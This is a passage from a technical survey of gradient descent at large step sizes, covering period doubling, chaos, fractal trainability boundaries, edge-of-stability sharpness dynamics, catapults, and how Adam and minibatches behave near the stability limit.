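| 1.598 to 2 | As before, but trajectories can cross between valleys |
| above 2 | Diverges |

Both minima have sharpness 2, so they are stable for η < 1, and almost every start with |x| < √(1 + 2/η) then converges to one of them. With r = x² − 1, the loss is r²/4, and one step multiplies r by a quadratic function of r whose lowest value is −η − η²/4. The loss falls throughout the basin as long as this value is at least −1, which means η ≤ 2(√2 − 1) ≈ 0.828. At η = 0.95, a step from x = 1.25 to 0.58 raises the loss from 0.079 to 0.109, but the iterates still converge.

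Above η = 1 we can look for two points that the map sends to each other. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives their sum, √(1 + 3/η), and their product, 1/η. The points are therefore

x± = ½[√(1 + 3/η) ± √(1 − 1/η)].

They coincide at η = 1 and separate continuously as η grows. At η = 1.1 they are 0.815 and 1.116. The curvature is 0.99 at the first point and 2.74 at the second, on either side of 2/η = 1.82. A small displacement from the orbit shrinks at the flatter point and grows at the sharper one. Over two steps, the orbit's derivative is the product of the two factors 1 − ηL″, which simplifies to

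9 − 2(1 + η)².

At η = 1.1 this is 0.18, so every two steps shrink a small displacement by more than 80 per cent. The loss keeps alternating between 0.028 and 0.015.

The derivative over two steps falls from 1 at η = 1 to −1 at η = √5 − 1 ≈ 1.236. Beyond that, each of the two points splits as the minimum did, and the orbit has period four. At η = 1.25, for example, the iterates cycle through 0.66, 1.12, 0.76 and 1.16. The period keeps doubling at ever closer step sizes, and the ratio of each gap to the next approaches Feigenbaum's constant, about 4.669. All the doublings are complete by η ≈ 1.302.

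Chaos then appears, but some ranges of larger η have stable cycles instead. Hofmann finds these cycles with a theorem by David Singer. By this theorem, every attracting cycle of a map of this kind attracts at least one point where G′ = 0. The only such points here are ±√((1 + η)/(3η)), so following their trajectories reveals every attracting cycle.

The two valleys stay separate until η = √27/2 − 1 ≈ 1.598. Above this value, an iterate can overshoot so far up the outer wall that the next step carries it over the central hill. At η = 1.7, for example, the iterates go from 0.728 to 1.310 to −0.283.

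At η = 2 the motion is chaotic but has an exact formula. Write x = √2 cos φ. The triple-angle formula then gives

G(x) = 3x − 2x³ = −√2 cos 3φ,

so apart from the sign each step triples the angle. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ in φ grows to order 1 in about 21 steps. Long-run averages remain predictable: for almost every start the average loss is 0.125, half the height of the central hill.

For η up to 2, iterates that start between −√(1 + 2/η) and √(1 + 2/η) stay in that interval. Its endpoints form the outer period-two orbit, which exists at every step size. When η exceeds 2, some steps from inside the interval land outside it, and the iterates then grow without bound. Only an exceptional set of starting points keeps the iterates inside the interval.

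Mathematicians knew this sequence long before anyone applied it to training. Hofmann identifies G, up to scaling and a sign, with a family of cubic maps studied by Robert May and later by Rogers and Whitley. He also analyzes a chain of 2n layers with one weight each, all starting equal. When he measures the step size by c = nη, the minima lose stability at c = 1 for every depth. In the limit of many layers, the period-two orbit is stable up to c ≈ 1.252 and the doublings end at c ≈ 1.327, close to the values for two layers, but the divergence threshold goes to infinity.

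### A test for stable oscillation

A minimum that loses stability because the factor 1 − ηλ passes −1 undergoes what is called a flip bifurcation. Whether a stable period-two orbit replaces it depends on higher derivatives of the loss. Let z be the displacement from a minimum in one dimension, and let λ, b and c be the second, third and fourth derivatives of L there. Exactly at the stability limit, η = 2/λ, one step is

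z → −z − (b/λ)z² − (c/3λ)z³,

plus smaller terms. Substituting this formula into itself gives the result of two steps. The quadratic terms cancel, leaving

z → z − 2[b²/λ² − c/(3λ)]z³.

If the bracket is positive, the cubic term pulls the iterates inward. For η slightly above the limit, the linear term pushes them outward, and they settle where the two effects balance. Multiplying the bracket by 3λ² gives the test

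3(L‴)² − L″L⁗ > 0.

The distance from the minimum grows like the square root of ηλ − 2. For the two-valley loss, the test gives 3 · 36 − 2 · 6 = 96, which is positive, so a stable orbit appears.

Chen and Bruna (2022) introduced this test in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates* and proved that the orbit exists when L‴ is nonzero at the minimum. They also treated the case L‴ = 0. At a minimum where g fits the target and g′ is nonzero, a squared loss (g(x) − y)² passes the test if g′g‴ < 6(g″)². The hyperbolic tangent, the sigmoid, the exponential and many other functions satisfy this inequality. Gan (2026) proved in *Product-Stability* that nearby iterates converge to the orbit.

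A loss can pass either because its curvature differs between the two sides of the minimum, which makes L‴ nonzero, or because its curvature falls on both sides, which makes L⁗ negative. The loss x²/2 + x⁴/4 fails because its curvature rises on both sides. Just below the stability limit, an unstable period-two orbit at x = ±√(2/η − 1) surrounds the minimum. At η = 1.9, only starting points with |x| < 0.229 converge. This basin shrinks to nothing as η approaches 2, and the iterates diverge when η exceeds 2.

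Some practitioners clip gradients, capping their length at a fixed value. On a parabola, this prevents divergence but doesn't produce an attracting cycle. With curvature λ = 1, a cap of 1 and step size η = 2.5, every start between 1 and 1.5 moves down by 2.5 and then back up by 2.5. Each start therefore has its own cycle, which neither attracts nor repels nearby points. *Physics-Inspired Optimizers beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits the analysis of such clipped cycles to Yuan and Wen.

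The test describes only small oscillations near the minimum. *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation* (2022) shows that for symmetric one-dimensional losses whose curvature decreases away from the minimum, gradient descent above the stability limit converges to the period-two orbit from almost every starting point. For the two-valley loss, Chen and Bruna proved convergence to the orbit from almost every starting point between 0 and 1 when η is between 1 and 1.121. At the upper value, the derivative of the two-step map at the orbit is zero.

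Mulayoff and Stich (2026), in *On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD*, generalized the test to many dimensions. Let v be the unit eigenvector of the largest Hessian eigenvalue, and let bᵢ be the third derivative of the loss taken twice along v and once along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. Stable oscillation requires

3 Σᵢ bᵢ²/λᵢ − c > 0,

where c is now the fourth derivative along v. All the terms in the sum are nonnegative at a minimum, so the directions other than v can only help to stabilize the oscillation. They help because the oscillation displaces the parameters slightly toward lower sharpness in those directions.

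Mulayoff and Stich also found that minibatch training can be less stable than a linear analysis suggests. A single unstable minibatch can make the nonlinear iterates diverge in expectation, even if the minibatches are stable on average. If every minibatch is linearly stable, the iterates remain stable in expectation.

### Oscillation beside a manifold of minima

On a manifold of minima the Hessian has zero eigenvalues, so the sum in the test would divide by zero. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (Gan, 2026) handles this by separating motion across the manifold from motion along it. The test then includes only the nonzero eigenvalues. In the flat directions, the oscillation causes the same kind of drift toward lower sharpness as label noise. If p is the size of the oscillation, two steps move the parameters along the manifold by approximately

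−ηp² ∇S,

where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness along the manifold. The oscillation thus performs gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size that depends on its own amplitude.

Gan proves that this mechanism can restore convergence. If a minimum has sharpness exactly 2/η and passes the test, and the sharpness changes to first order along the manifold there, gradient descent from any point close enough to that minimum converges to some minimum on the manifold. The proof also assumes that the largest eigenvalue is distinct and the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to the manifold.

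For the two-parameter network, the left side of the test equals 96/S² at a minimum with sharpness S. Every minimum passes, but the very sharp ones pass only narrowly, so little restrains the oscillation around them. This helps explain why large oscillations can carry the network to a minimum whose sharpness is well below the stability limit.

Other losses of the form l(xy) stop much closer to the limit. *Product-Stability* applies the one-dimensional test to l itself. Let α be the value of 3(l‴)² − l″l⁗ at the minimum of l. If α is positive and training starts near a minimum slightly sharper than the limit, it ends with sharpness

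2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α,

up to smaller terms, when η is small. The result is below 2/η because the oscillation takes some time to die out after the sharpness has crossed the limit, and the drift continues in the meantime. For the loss (x²y² − 1)², which corresponds to a four-layer network with two pairs of equal weights, the formula gives 2/η − 8η. At η = 0.01 that is 199.92, against a limit of 200. Cross-entropy for two classes also has a positive α. For the squared loss (xy − 1)² α is zero and the formula doesn't apply.

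*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) studies the flattest minima on the manifold, which may themselves form a smaller manifold. In suitable coordinates, gradient descent oscillates in one direction across the manifold, contracts in all the others, and moves along the manifold toward lower sharpness. For least-squares problems that satisfy the paper's geometric conditions, three outcomes are possible near the flattest minima, whose sharpness we call S*.

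- If η < 2/S*, the iterates converge exponentially fast, in general to a minimum slightly sharper than the flattest ones.
- If η = 2/S*, they converge to one of the flattest minima, but the distance decreases only like 1/√k after k steps.
- If η is slightly above 2/S*, they converge to a period-two orbit around one of the flattest minima.

In the two-parameter network, S* = 2, so the middle case is η = 1. If x and y start equal, their distance from the minimum after k steps is about 1/(4√k), which is still 0.0025 after 10,000 steps. The theorems cover deep matrix factorization under conditions on the layer widths and the target, and they allow any number of training examples. An earlier version allowed only one scalar output. The current theorems hold only near the flattest minima and for step sizes near the limit, so they don't cover further period doublings or chaos.

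Experiments show that these do occur in higher dimensions. Chen and Bruna factorized a matrix whose largest eigenvalue is μ₁. The iterates had period two for ημ₁ between 1 and 1.23, had period four up to 1.28, and looked chaotic beyond that. The thresholds 1 and 1.23 agree with those for the two-valley loss, where the doublings continue to 1.302, so part of the apparently chaotic range may consist of cycles with longer periods. When ημ₁ was slightly above 1, runs diverged if η(μ₁ + μ₂) exceeded about 2, where μ₂ is the second eigenvalue. For a single ReLU unit with an output weight, Chen and Bruna proved that gradient descent can learn the right direction while the sizes of the weights keep oscillating.

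*The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) finds that the period-two branch also appears continuously just above the threshold in two-layer linear networks of any width. In *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training*, Kalra, He and Barkeshli (2025) observed period doubling and chaos in a two-layer linear network trained on one example. They found the same sequence in more realistic networks trained on synthetic data, but only a remnant of it on real data.

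### The edge of the convergence region

Chaos can also affect training when the minima are stable. Liang and Montúfar study the factorization of a number c into the inner product of two vectors, with loss (u·v − c)²/2. Write S for ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² at the start. For almost every start, gradient descent converges to a global minimum if η is below

min{1/|c|, 8/(S + √(S² − 16c(u·v − c)))}

and fails to converge to one if η is above it. The first term is the step size at which even the flattest minima become unstable, and the second depends on the starting point. For the two-parameter network, where c = 1, the critical step size from (2, 0.1) is 0.85. The earlier convergence theorem of Wang and colleagues stops at 1/3.

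For a fixed η below 1, the formula defines a region of starting points in the (x, y) plane. Its boundary is the ellipse

x² + y² − ηxy = 4/η − η.

What gradient descent does on this ellipse is easy to calculate. Describe its points by an angle φ, with

x + y = 2√(2/η + 1) cos φ,  x − y = 2√(2/η − 1) sin φ.

Then the error 1 − xy equals −(2/η) cos 2φ, and the triple-angle formulas show that one step takes φ to π − 3φ. The map wraps the ellipse around itself three times, so small differences in angle triple at every step. As η approaches 2, the ellipse flattens to a segment of the line x = y, and the formula becomes the exact solution for the two-valley loss at η = 2.

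A trajectory that starts just inside the ellipse can move chaotically before it settles at a minimum, and which minimum it reaches depends sensitively on where it starts. At η = 0.5, the ellipse crosses the x-axis at x = 2.739. Starting from y = 0 and x = 2.60, 2.65 and 2.70, gradient descent ends at minima with sharpness of about 2.9, 3.8 and 2.0, respectively. Gradient flow from the same points ends at minima with sharpness of 7.0, 7.3 and 7.6.

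Liang and Montúfar prove that every neighbourhood of a boundary point contains starting points that converge to the saddle at the origin and others that converge to arbitrarily sharp minima. Such unstable endpoints attract only a measure-zero set of starting points. But for any range of sharpness between 2|c| and 2/η, the neighbourhood also contains a positive-measure set of starting points whose trajectories end in that range. Large steps therefore do not favour flat or balanced minima from every starting point.

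They also measure chaos by topological entropy, the exponential rate at which the number of distinguishable trajectories grows with their length. It is at least ln 3, so there are at least about 3ᵏ distinguishable trajectories of length k. For the two-parameter network, gradient descent conserves no continuous function of the parameters except constants, whereas gradient flow conserves x² − y².

### How folding creates fractals

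Liang and Montúfar show that penalizing large parameters, by adding (ρ/2)(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) to the loss, can make training less predictable near the boundary between convergence and divergence. For suitable ρ, this boundary changes from a smooth ellipse to a fractal, with detail at every scale.

The same threefold folding causes this, but here it acts on a whole region around the boundary. The boundary maps onto itself, so it must consist of three pieces, each a distorted copy of the whole. A smooth closed curve such as the ellipse can satisfy this, but any irregularity must reappear in every copy, and in every copy of those copies. With the penalty and c = 0, some starting points very far from the origin converge if u·v is extremely small. The convergence region therefore has a spike that reaches to infinity, and the folding repeats this spike infinitely many times.

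Liang and Montúfar used the problem's symmetry to reduce the boundary to a curve in the plane, and estimated its box-counting dimension as 1.249 for c = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2. Halving the width of the boxes multiplies the number needed to cover the curve by about 2.4, compared with 2 for a smooth curve. Knowing the starting point ten times more precisely therefore reduces the area in which the outcome is uncertain by a factor of only about 5.6. Even where training converges, it can end at either the nearest or the farthest minimum of the penalized loss, whereas with small enough steps it always reaches the nearest.

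Folding is probably common. Liang and Montúfar prove that for networks with polynomial activations and losses, and for all but finitely many step sizes, the gradient descent map is a covering map after removing a set of measure zero. This means that it is locally one-to-one but may send several regions onto the same region. Chaos of the kind described also requires a region whose image covers it several times, and they have not proved that general networks have one.

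A loss with fine ripples produces chaos in another way. Kong and Tao (2020), in *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent*, studied losses that combine a broad shape with rapid small oscillations, for example

(x² − 1)²/4 + x/8 + ε[sin(x/ε) + sin(√2x/ε)], with ε = 0.01.

The ripples change the loss by at most 0.02, but their slope can reach 2.4 and their curvature 300. Gradient descent can resolve them only if η is below about 0.007. At η = 0.1, a single step can jump across several ripples, so the slopes at successive iterates are almost unrelated. The ripples then act like random noise, although the algorithm is deterministic, and the iterates settle into a statistical distribution instead of converging to a point.

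Fractals also appear when one varies the step size instead of the starting point. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) trained small networks across a grid of hyperparameters, such as separate step sizes for two layers, and recorded which runs converged and which diverged. The networks had 16 hidden units, and most experiments used as many training examples as parameters. The boundary between convergence and divergence showed new detail at every magnification, over more than ten orders of magnitude. This held for tanh, ReLU and linear activations, for minibatch training, and for training on a single example. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025) reports that his estimates of the boundary's fractal dimension ranged from 1.17 to 1.98, and finds similar boundaries for small transformers.

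Such pictures can't prove that a boundary is fractal at every scale, but they show that the effect doesn't need a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) obtained fractal boundaries by adding a cosine ripple to a simple loss. The fractal boundaries appeared once the ripple was rough enough to make the loss non-convex.

### Logistic regression

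Gradient descent can cycle even when the loss is convex. For logistic regression, whose loss is convex, the outcome depends on whether the data are linearly separable. If they are, the loss tends to zero with any constant step size, although large steps can make it oscillate at first. The curvature of the loss also tends to zero as the classifier becomes more confident, so the sharpness eventually falls below 2/η.

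Jingfeng Wu and colleagues proved in 2024 that the oscillation ends after a number of steps at most proportional to the step size η. After t further steps, the loss is of order 1/(ηt), up to logarithmic factors. So with a budget of T steps, a step size proportional to T brings the loss down to about 1/T² despite the early oscillation, whereas a small fixed step size brings it down only to about 1/T.

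If the classes overlap, the minimum is at finite weights and has positive sharpness λ. The simplest case is one input value with two contradictory labels, whose loss is

ln(1 + eʷ) + ln(1 + e⁻ʷ).

The loss has its minimum at w = 0, where the curvature is λ = 1/2, so the limit on the step size is 2/λ = 4. At η = 5 the iterates alternate between about 1.78 and −1.78. They cannot diverge, because the gradient never exceeds 1 in size and the curvature decreases on both sides of the minimum.

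Meng, Orvieto and Cao (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, showed that a sequence of period doublings begins at η = 2/λ. They also showed that attracting cycles can exist below this limit. With a single weight, any step size below 1/λ guarantees convergence from every start. But for every step size between 1/λ and 2/λ, there is a dataset on which some starts lead to a stable cycle, even though starts near the minimum still converge to it. With more weights, such cycles can occur even below 1/λ.

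*Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that in higher dimensions there are datasets with cycles for every step size below 2/λ. These datasets include a few extremely large examples that contribute to the gradient only when the iterates land in certain places. The paper leaves open whether cycles below the limit disappear when all examples have the same length. If they do, gradient descent on such data could converge from every starting point at any step size below 2/λ.

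## How do neural networks train at the stability limit?

In small models, gradient descent above the stability limit can oscillate without diverging. Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that full-batch gradient descent brings ordinary neural networks to this limit and keeps them there at almost every practical step size.

In their basic experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With squared loss and the small step size η = 2/600, the sharpness dipped briefly and then rose for the rest of training, staying below the limit 2/η = 600. They call this rise progressive sharpening. They then trained the same network with η = 0.01, which lowers the limit to 200. Once the sharpness passed 200, the parameters began to oscillate along the leading eigenvector of the Hessian with growing amplitude, as they would on a quadratic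 loss. For about 215 steps the oscillation was too small to affect the loss much, and then the loss spiked. The oscillation then subsided, and the sharpness stayed at 200 or slightly above. In this phase, called the edge of stability, the loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods.

The same thing happened in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with both squared loss and cross-entropy, and in deep linear networks, standard image classifiers and a transformer trained on Wikipedia text. However, in wide or shallow networks, or on easy data, the sharpness may rise too little to reach the limit. With cross-entropy, the sharpness often falls again near the end of training, as in logistic regression, because the loss curves less when the predictions are confident.

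To check that the step size sets the level at which sharpness stops rising, Cohen and colleagues trained with η = 2/200 for 6,000 steps and then switched to η = 2/300. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new limit of 300. Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured this behaviour in 2020 from experiments with minibatches, but had not run full-batch training.

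### How far gradient flow describes training

Cohen and colleagues also approximated gradient flow with a Runge–Kutta method, which is far more accurate than Euler's method. For many networks, gradient descent followed the flow closely until the sharpness reached 2/η, and then departed from it. The deep linear network and the transformer departed from the flow earlier.

For a VGG image classifier with batch normalization, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6 along the gradient flow. To stay below the stability limit, gradient descent would need a step size under 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009. The flow reaches 99 per cent training accuracy at t = 14.91, so gradient descent would need at least 16,622 steps of that size to get there. With η = 0.16, it reached the same accuracy in 329 steps. The limit at that step size is 12.5, so training leaves the flow when the sharpness has about doubled from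 its initial value.

Gradient flow therefore describes the early part of training well in many networks, but it describes whole runs well only when the step size is impractically small or the sharpness rises little. The close agreement that Elkabetz and Cohen found at η = 0.001 is consistent with this, because the sharpness limit 2/η was 2,000. The descent lemma also stops being useful at the edge of stability. Cohen and colleagues tried resetting η to 1/(current sharpness) at every step, and the loss fell every time. But training was much slower than with η fixed at 1/(initial sharpness), even though the fixed step size often raised the loss.

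### Self-stabilization

Why does the oscillation subside? Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, trace it to the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the loss. Take a point θ* where the sharpness S is exactly 2/η, and let u be the leading unit eigenvector of the Hessian there. Suppose the gradient at θ* has no component along u, and displace the parameters by xu. The gradient becomes

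∇L(θ* + xu) = ∇L + (2/η)xu + (x²/2)∇³L(u, u) + …

The vector ∇³L(u, u) is the gradient of uᵀHu with u held fixed. When a symmetric matrix H changes slightly by dH, its leading eigenvalue changes by uᵀ(dH)u, so this vector equals ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness. One step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by −η, and its three terms then have separate effects:

- −η∇L is ordinary descent. It changes the sharpness by ηα, where α = −∇L · ∇S. Progressive sharpening means that α is positive.
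- −2xu takes x to −x, which is the oscillation.
- −(ηx²/2)∇S lowers the sharpness by ηβx²/2, where β = ‖∇S‖².

The cubic term depends on x², so it pushes in the same direction on both sides of the valley. Oscillation causes the same drift along a manifold of minima, except that here ordinary descent keeps pushing the sharpness back up.

Now let y be the excess of the sharpness over 2/η. A step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y) = −(1 + ηy), and the reduced system is

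x → −(1 + ηy)x,  y → y + η(α − βx²/2).

To follow one cycle, take η = 0.01, α = 0.04 and β = 800, and start at the limit of 200 with x = 0.0001. The oscillation raises the loss by about Sx²/2, which is x²/η. Approximate values are:

| Step | Size of x | Sharpness | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.000001 |
| 1,520 | 0.01 | 200.6 | 0.01 |
| 1,820 | 0.034 | 200 | 0.12 |
| 2,120 | 0.01 | 199.4 | 0.01 |
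| 3,650 | 0.0001 | 200 | 0.000001 |

For the first 1,500 steps, the sharpness rises slowly above the limit and x grows, at first imperceptibly. When x passes √(2α/β) = 0.01, the cubic push outweighs progressive sharpening and the sharpness starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until the sharpness is back at 200, where the loss peaks. By then the push is strong enough to drive the sharpness below the limit, so the oscillation shrinks until progressive sharpening outweighs the push again.

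For small η, the size of x and the value of y follow a pair of differential equations equivalent to the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey. They conserve

βx²/(2α) − ln(βx²/(2α)) + y²/α,

so in this approximation the cycles neither grow nor die out. In the networks that Damian and colleagues trained, the cycles did die out after a few rounds. The system settled at its fixed point, where y = 0 and x alternates between √(2α/β) and −√(2α/β). There the two pushes on the sharpness cancel.

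These dynamics occur along u and ∇S, while descent continues almost undisturbed in the other directions. Averaged over the oscillation, gradient descent behaves as if the part of the gradient that would raise the sharpness further were removed. It approximately follows projected gradient descent for minimizing L subject to S ≤ 2/η. The loss falls steadily along this constrained path, but the oscillation adds a bounded amount to it, so the observed loss decreases consistently only over long periods.

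Damian and colleagues proved, under assumptions about the higher derivatives, that gradient descent stays near the constrained path for on the order of 1/(η√α) steps, roughly the timescale of one cycle. Their predictions of the loss and sharpness matched training in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a two-layer transformer, all with squared loss. The gradient flow path moved steadily away from the gradient descent path. With logistic loss, the fourth derivative was sometimes too large for the cubic expansion, so they needed a more general version.

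The theory covers the case where only one eigenvalue is at the stability limit. In practice, the next few eigenvalues also rise to about 2/η, and the motion then looks much more chaotic. The derivation also assumes that α is positive, so it explains why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η but not why it rises.

### The catapult effect

A run can also start above the limit. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed that the loss may then shoot up for a few steps before training converges at a much flatter point. They call this the catapult effect. Their simplest model is the linear network that illustrated the tangent kernel, now with n hidden units and target 0, so that

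f = u·v/√n,  L = f²/2.

Its kernel, which is close to the sharpness in a wide network, is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. Substituting the gradient descent update gives, with no approximation,

f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)f,  λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

The outcome depends on how η compares with λ₀, the initial value of λ. If η is below 2/λ₀, f shrinks and λ hardly changes. If η is between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, f grows at first. But ηλ − 4 is negative, so λ falls, and it falls faster as f grows. After a number of steps proportional to ln n, λ drops below 2/η and the loss converges to zero. If η is above 4/λ₀, λ grows along with f and training diverges.

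With n = 1,000, λ₀ = 2, f = 1 and η = 1.5, the loss rises from 0.5 to 185 in five steps. On the sixth step λ falls to 0.56, and it eventually settles at about 0.12, well below the stability limit of 2/η ≈ 1.33.

Lewkowycz and colleagues found that deep ReLU networks could train at step sizes up to about 12/λ₀. A wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10 reached its best test accuracy at step sizes in the catapult range.

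In both a catapult and self-stabilization, a growing oscillation lowers the curvature, but the two begin differently. A catapult requires a step size too large for the starting point. It typically happens once, within about the first hundred steps, and can leave the sharpness far below the limit. At the edge of stability, the sharpness approaches the limit from below, overshoots it slightly, and returns to it repeatedly. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* notes that progressive sharpening brings the sharpness back up to 2/η after a catapult, so self-stabilization can follow. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the edge of stability as an endless series of very small catapults.

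This also gives a reason for warmup. If the step size starts far above the limit, the parameters may diverge before the sharpness has time to fall. Damian and colleagues point out that if the step size increases gradually, the sharpness exceeds the limit only a little at a time, and each small excess brings the sharpness down.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, changes the stability limit. On a quadratic, gradient descent with standard (Polyak) momentum is stable up to a sharpness of (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice β = 0.9. Nesterov's version, which computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point, has the lower limit (2 + 2β)/((1 + 2β)η). In experiments by Cohen and colleagues, the sharpness rose to the limit for each method and levelled off.

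Adam divides each coordinate of its step by √v + ε, where v is a running average of that coordinate's squared gradient and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If D is the diagonal matrix of these divisors, local stability depends on D⁻¹H instead of H. The largest eigenvalue of D⁻¹H is the preconditioned sharpness. With D held fixed, its limit is

2(1 + β₁)/((1 − β₁)η),

where β₁ is Adam's momentum parameter. At the default β₁ = 0.9 this is 38/η. Cohen and a new group of coauthors confirmed the prediction in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022). They first froze D, and the preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and stayed there. It did the same when they ran Adam normally, and in other adaptive methods.

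The ordinary sharpness has no such upper limit under Adam. Larger gradients make v larger and the steps smaller. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that Adam can therefore keep moving into sharper regions throughout training.

The same adjustment gives Adam a way to stabilize itself that gradient descent lacks. On the parabola λx²/2, gradient descent above the limit diverges because the curvature never changes. Consider instead RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum. If x alternates between a and −a, then √v settles at λa, and each step must have length 2a:

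ηλa/(λa + ε) = 2a,  so  a = η/2 − ε/λ.

Such an orbit exists exactly when η > 2ε/λ. With a typical ε of 10⁻⁸, every practical step size satisfies this condition unless λ is tiny. RMSProp then generally oscillates around the minimum at a distance of about η/2, whatever the curvature.

In *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold*, Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues (2026) studied quadratics with any number of variables. They proved that above the critical step size 2ε/λ, where λ is now the largest eigenvalue, the minimum is unstable but every trajectory eventually enters a bounded region and stays there. The region's width is proportional to η, so lowering η later brings the parameters closer to the minimum. Inside the region, they computed period-two orbits, closed curves that the iterates wind around, and chaotic motion.

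Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, analysed the feedback with momentum included. When the steps are too large for the curvature, the gradients grow, v grows with them, and the steps shrink. When the steps are small enough for the gradients to decay, v decays too and the steps grow again. Fong and Yang argue that this feedback controls the curvature along the direction Adam is moving in, and only indirectly the largest eigenvalue. They rescale this "active curvature" so that its limit is 2. When they trained a residual network on 1,000 images with momentum switched off, the preconditioned sharpness stayed well above its own limit, while the active curvature stayed close to 2. A direction with very high curvature but almost no gradient raises the largest eigenvalue without affecting the run.

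At an active curvature of 2, consecutive gradients should point in nearly opposite directions. Fong and Yang observed such reversals in many networks, including GPT-2 medium trained full-batch on 64 fixed sequences. The loss kept falling during long stretches of reversal, and it was usually lower at the midpoint of two consecutive iterates than at either iterate. Their proofs with momentum cover only some quadratics.

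The nominal limits are not exact for every optimizer. *The Road Taken* (2026) reports systematic offsets from these limits when the same network is trained with different full-batch methods, and proposes a corrected measure that removes most of these offsets.

### Minibatches

With minibatches the sharpness of the full loss usually stays below 2/η, and it is lower for smaller batches. One possible reason is that each step depends on the curvature of the minibatch's own loss. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, therefore define the batch sharpness

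E[∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B] / E[‖∇L_B‖²],

where L_B is the loss on a random minibatch B, H_B is its Hessian and E is the average over minibatches. This is the average curvature of a minibatch's loss along its own gradient, with more weight on minibatches that have large gradients.

Two training examples with losses λx²/2 and λy²/2 show how the batch sharpness can differ from the sharpness of the full loss. The full loss is their average, λ(x² + y²)/4, with sharpness λ/2, so full-batch gradient descent is stable up to η = 4/λ. Training on one example at a time multiplies either x or y by 1 − ηλ at each step, so it diverges once η exceeds 2/λ. The batch sharpness is λ, which gives the correct limit of 2/λ. At that limit, the sharpness of the full loss is only 1/η.

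Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a small residual network on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10. The batch sharpness rose to 2/η and hovered there at every batch size, while the sharpness of the full loss levelled off at a lower value.

A quantity can be near 2/η even when curvature does not limit the training. Minibatch noise makes the parameters jitter even in a flat bowl, and Andreyev and Beneventano show that a similar-looking ratio, built from the full-batch Hessian, is close to 2/η whenever the parameters jitter. To distinguish the two cases, they changed the step size or batch size in the middle of a run. If the movement is only noise, a larger step size makes the jitter somewhat wider. Once the batch sharpness had reached 2/η, however, raising the step size or shrinking the batch made the loss spike and the parameters jump to a flatter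 region. The full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new limit in these runs, so it could not have caused the spikes.

Adding Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients, instead of sampling minibatches, did not hold the sharpness below 2/η, even when the noise had the same covariance as minibatch noise. This is presumably because the added noise leaves the Hessian at each step unchanged. Li, Malladi and Arora had found that such noise gave almost the same test accuracy as real minibatches. The results are compatible because one concerns accuracy and the other curvature, but stochastic differential equations that model minibatch noise only by its covariance may well predict the wrong sharpness.

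These experiments covered only image classification without momentum. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that with momentum β the batch sharpness levels off at 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and at 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. For β = 0.9 these values are 0.2/η, a tenth of the limit without momentum, and 3.8/η, almost twice that limit. The large-batch value is the full-batch limit with momentum, while the small-batch value would be expected if momentum only multiplied the step size by 1/(1 − β).

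The level where the full-batch sharpness settles depends on the whole history of the run, and Andreyev and Beneventano could not predict it. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the gap.

### Transformers and language models

Farid trained a very small transformer (one block, two attention heads, width 32) by full-batch gradient descent at 56 step sizes from each of three random starts. In the 144 runs that did not diverge, the final sharpness was between 1.00 and 1.21 times 2/η, with a median of 1.07. None of the runs settled at a fixed point. At small step sizes the loss alternated between higher and lower values at every step, and at larger ones it fluctuated irregularly.

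Farid continued 26 of these runs and computed the six largest Hessian eigenvalues at consecutive iterates. Between two and six of them exceeded 2/η at any time, and the largest was 5 to 14 per cent above it. Yet the average curvature along the steps equalled 2/η to within 0.2 per cent. Farid connects this to an identity in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*. A simple version follows from expanding the loss along one step:

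L(θₖ₊₁) − L(θₖ) = −η‖∇L(θₖ)‖²(1 − ηcₖ/2),

where cₖ is a weighted average of the curvature along the step. If the loss fluctuates for a long time with little net change, the right-hand sides must nearly add up to zero. The average of cₖ, weighted by the squared gradients, is then close to 2/η. The largest eigenvalue can be higher because the steps do not point exactly along its eigenvector. In Farid's runs the leading eigenvectors at consecutive iterates were almost perpendicular, which suggests that several steep directions keep changing places. Self-stabilization with a single eigenvalue does not describe this case.

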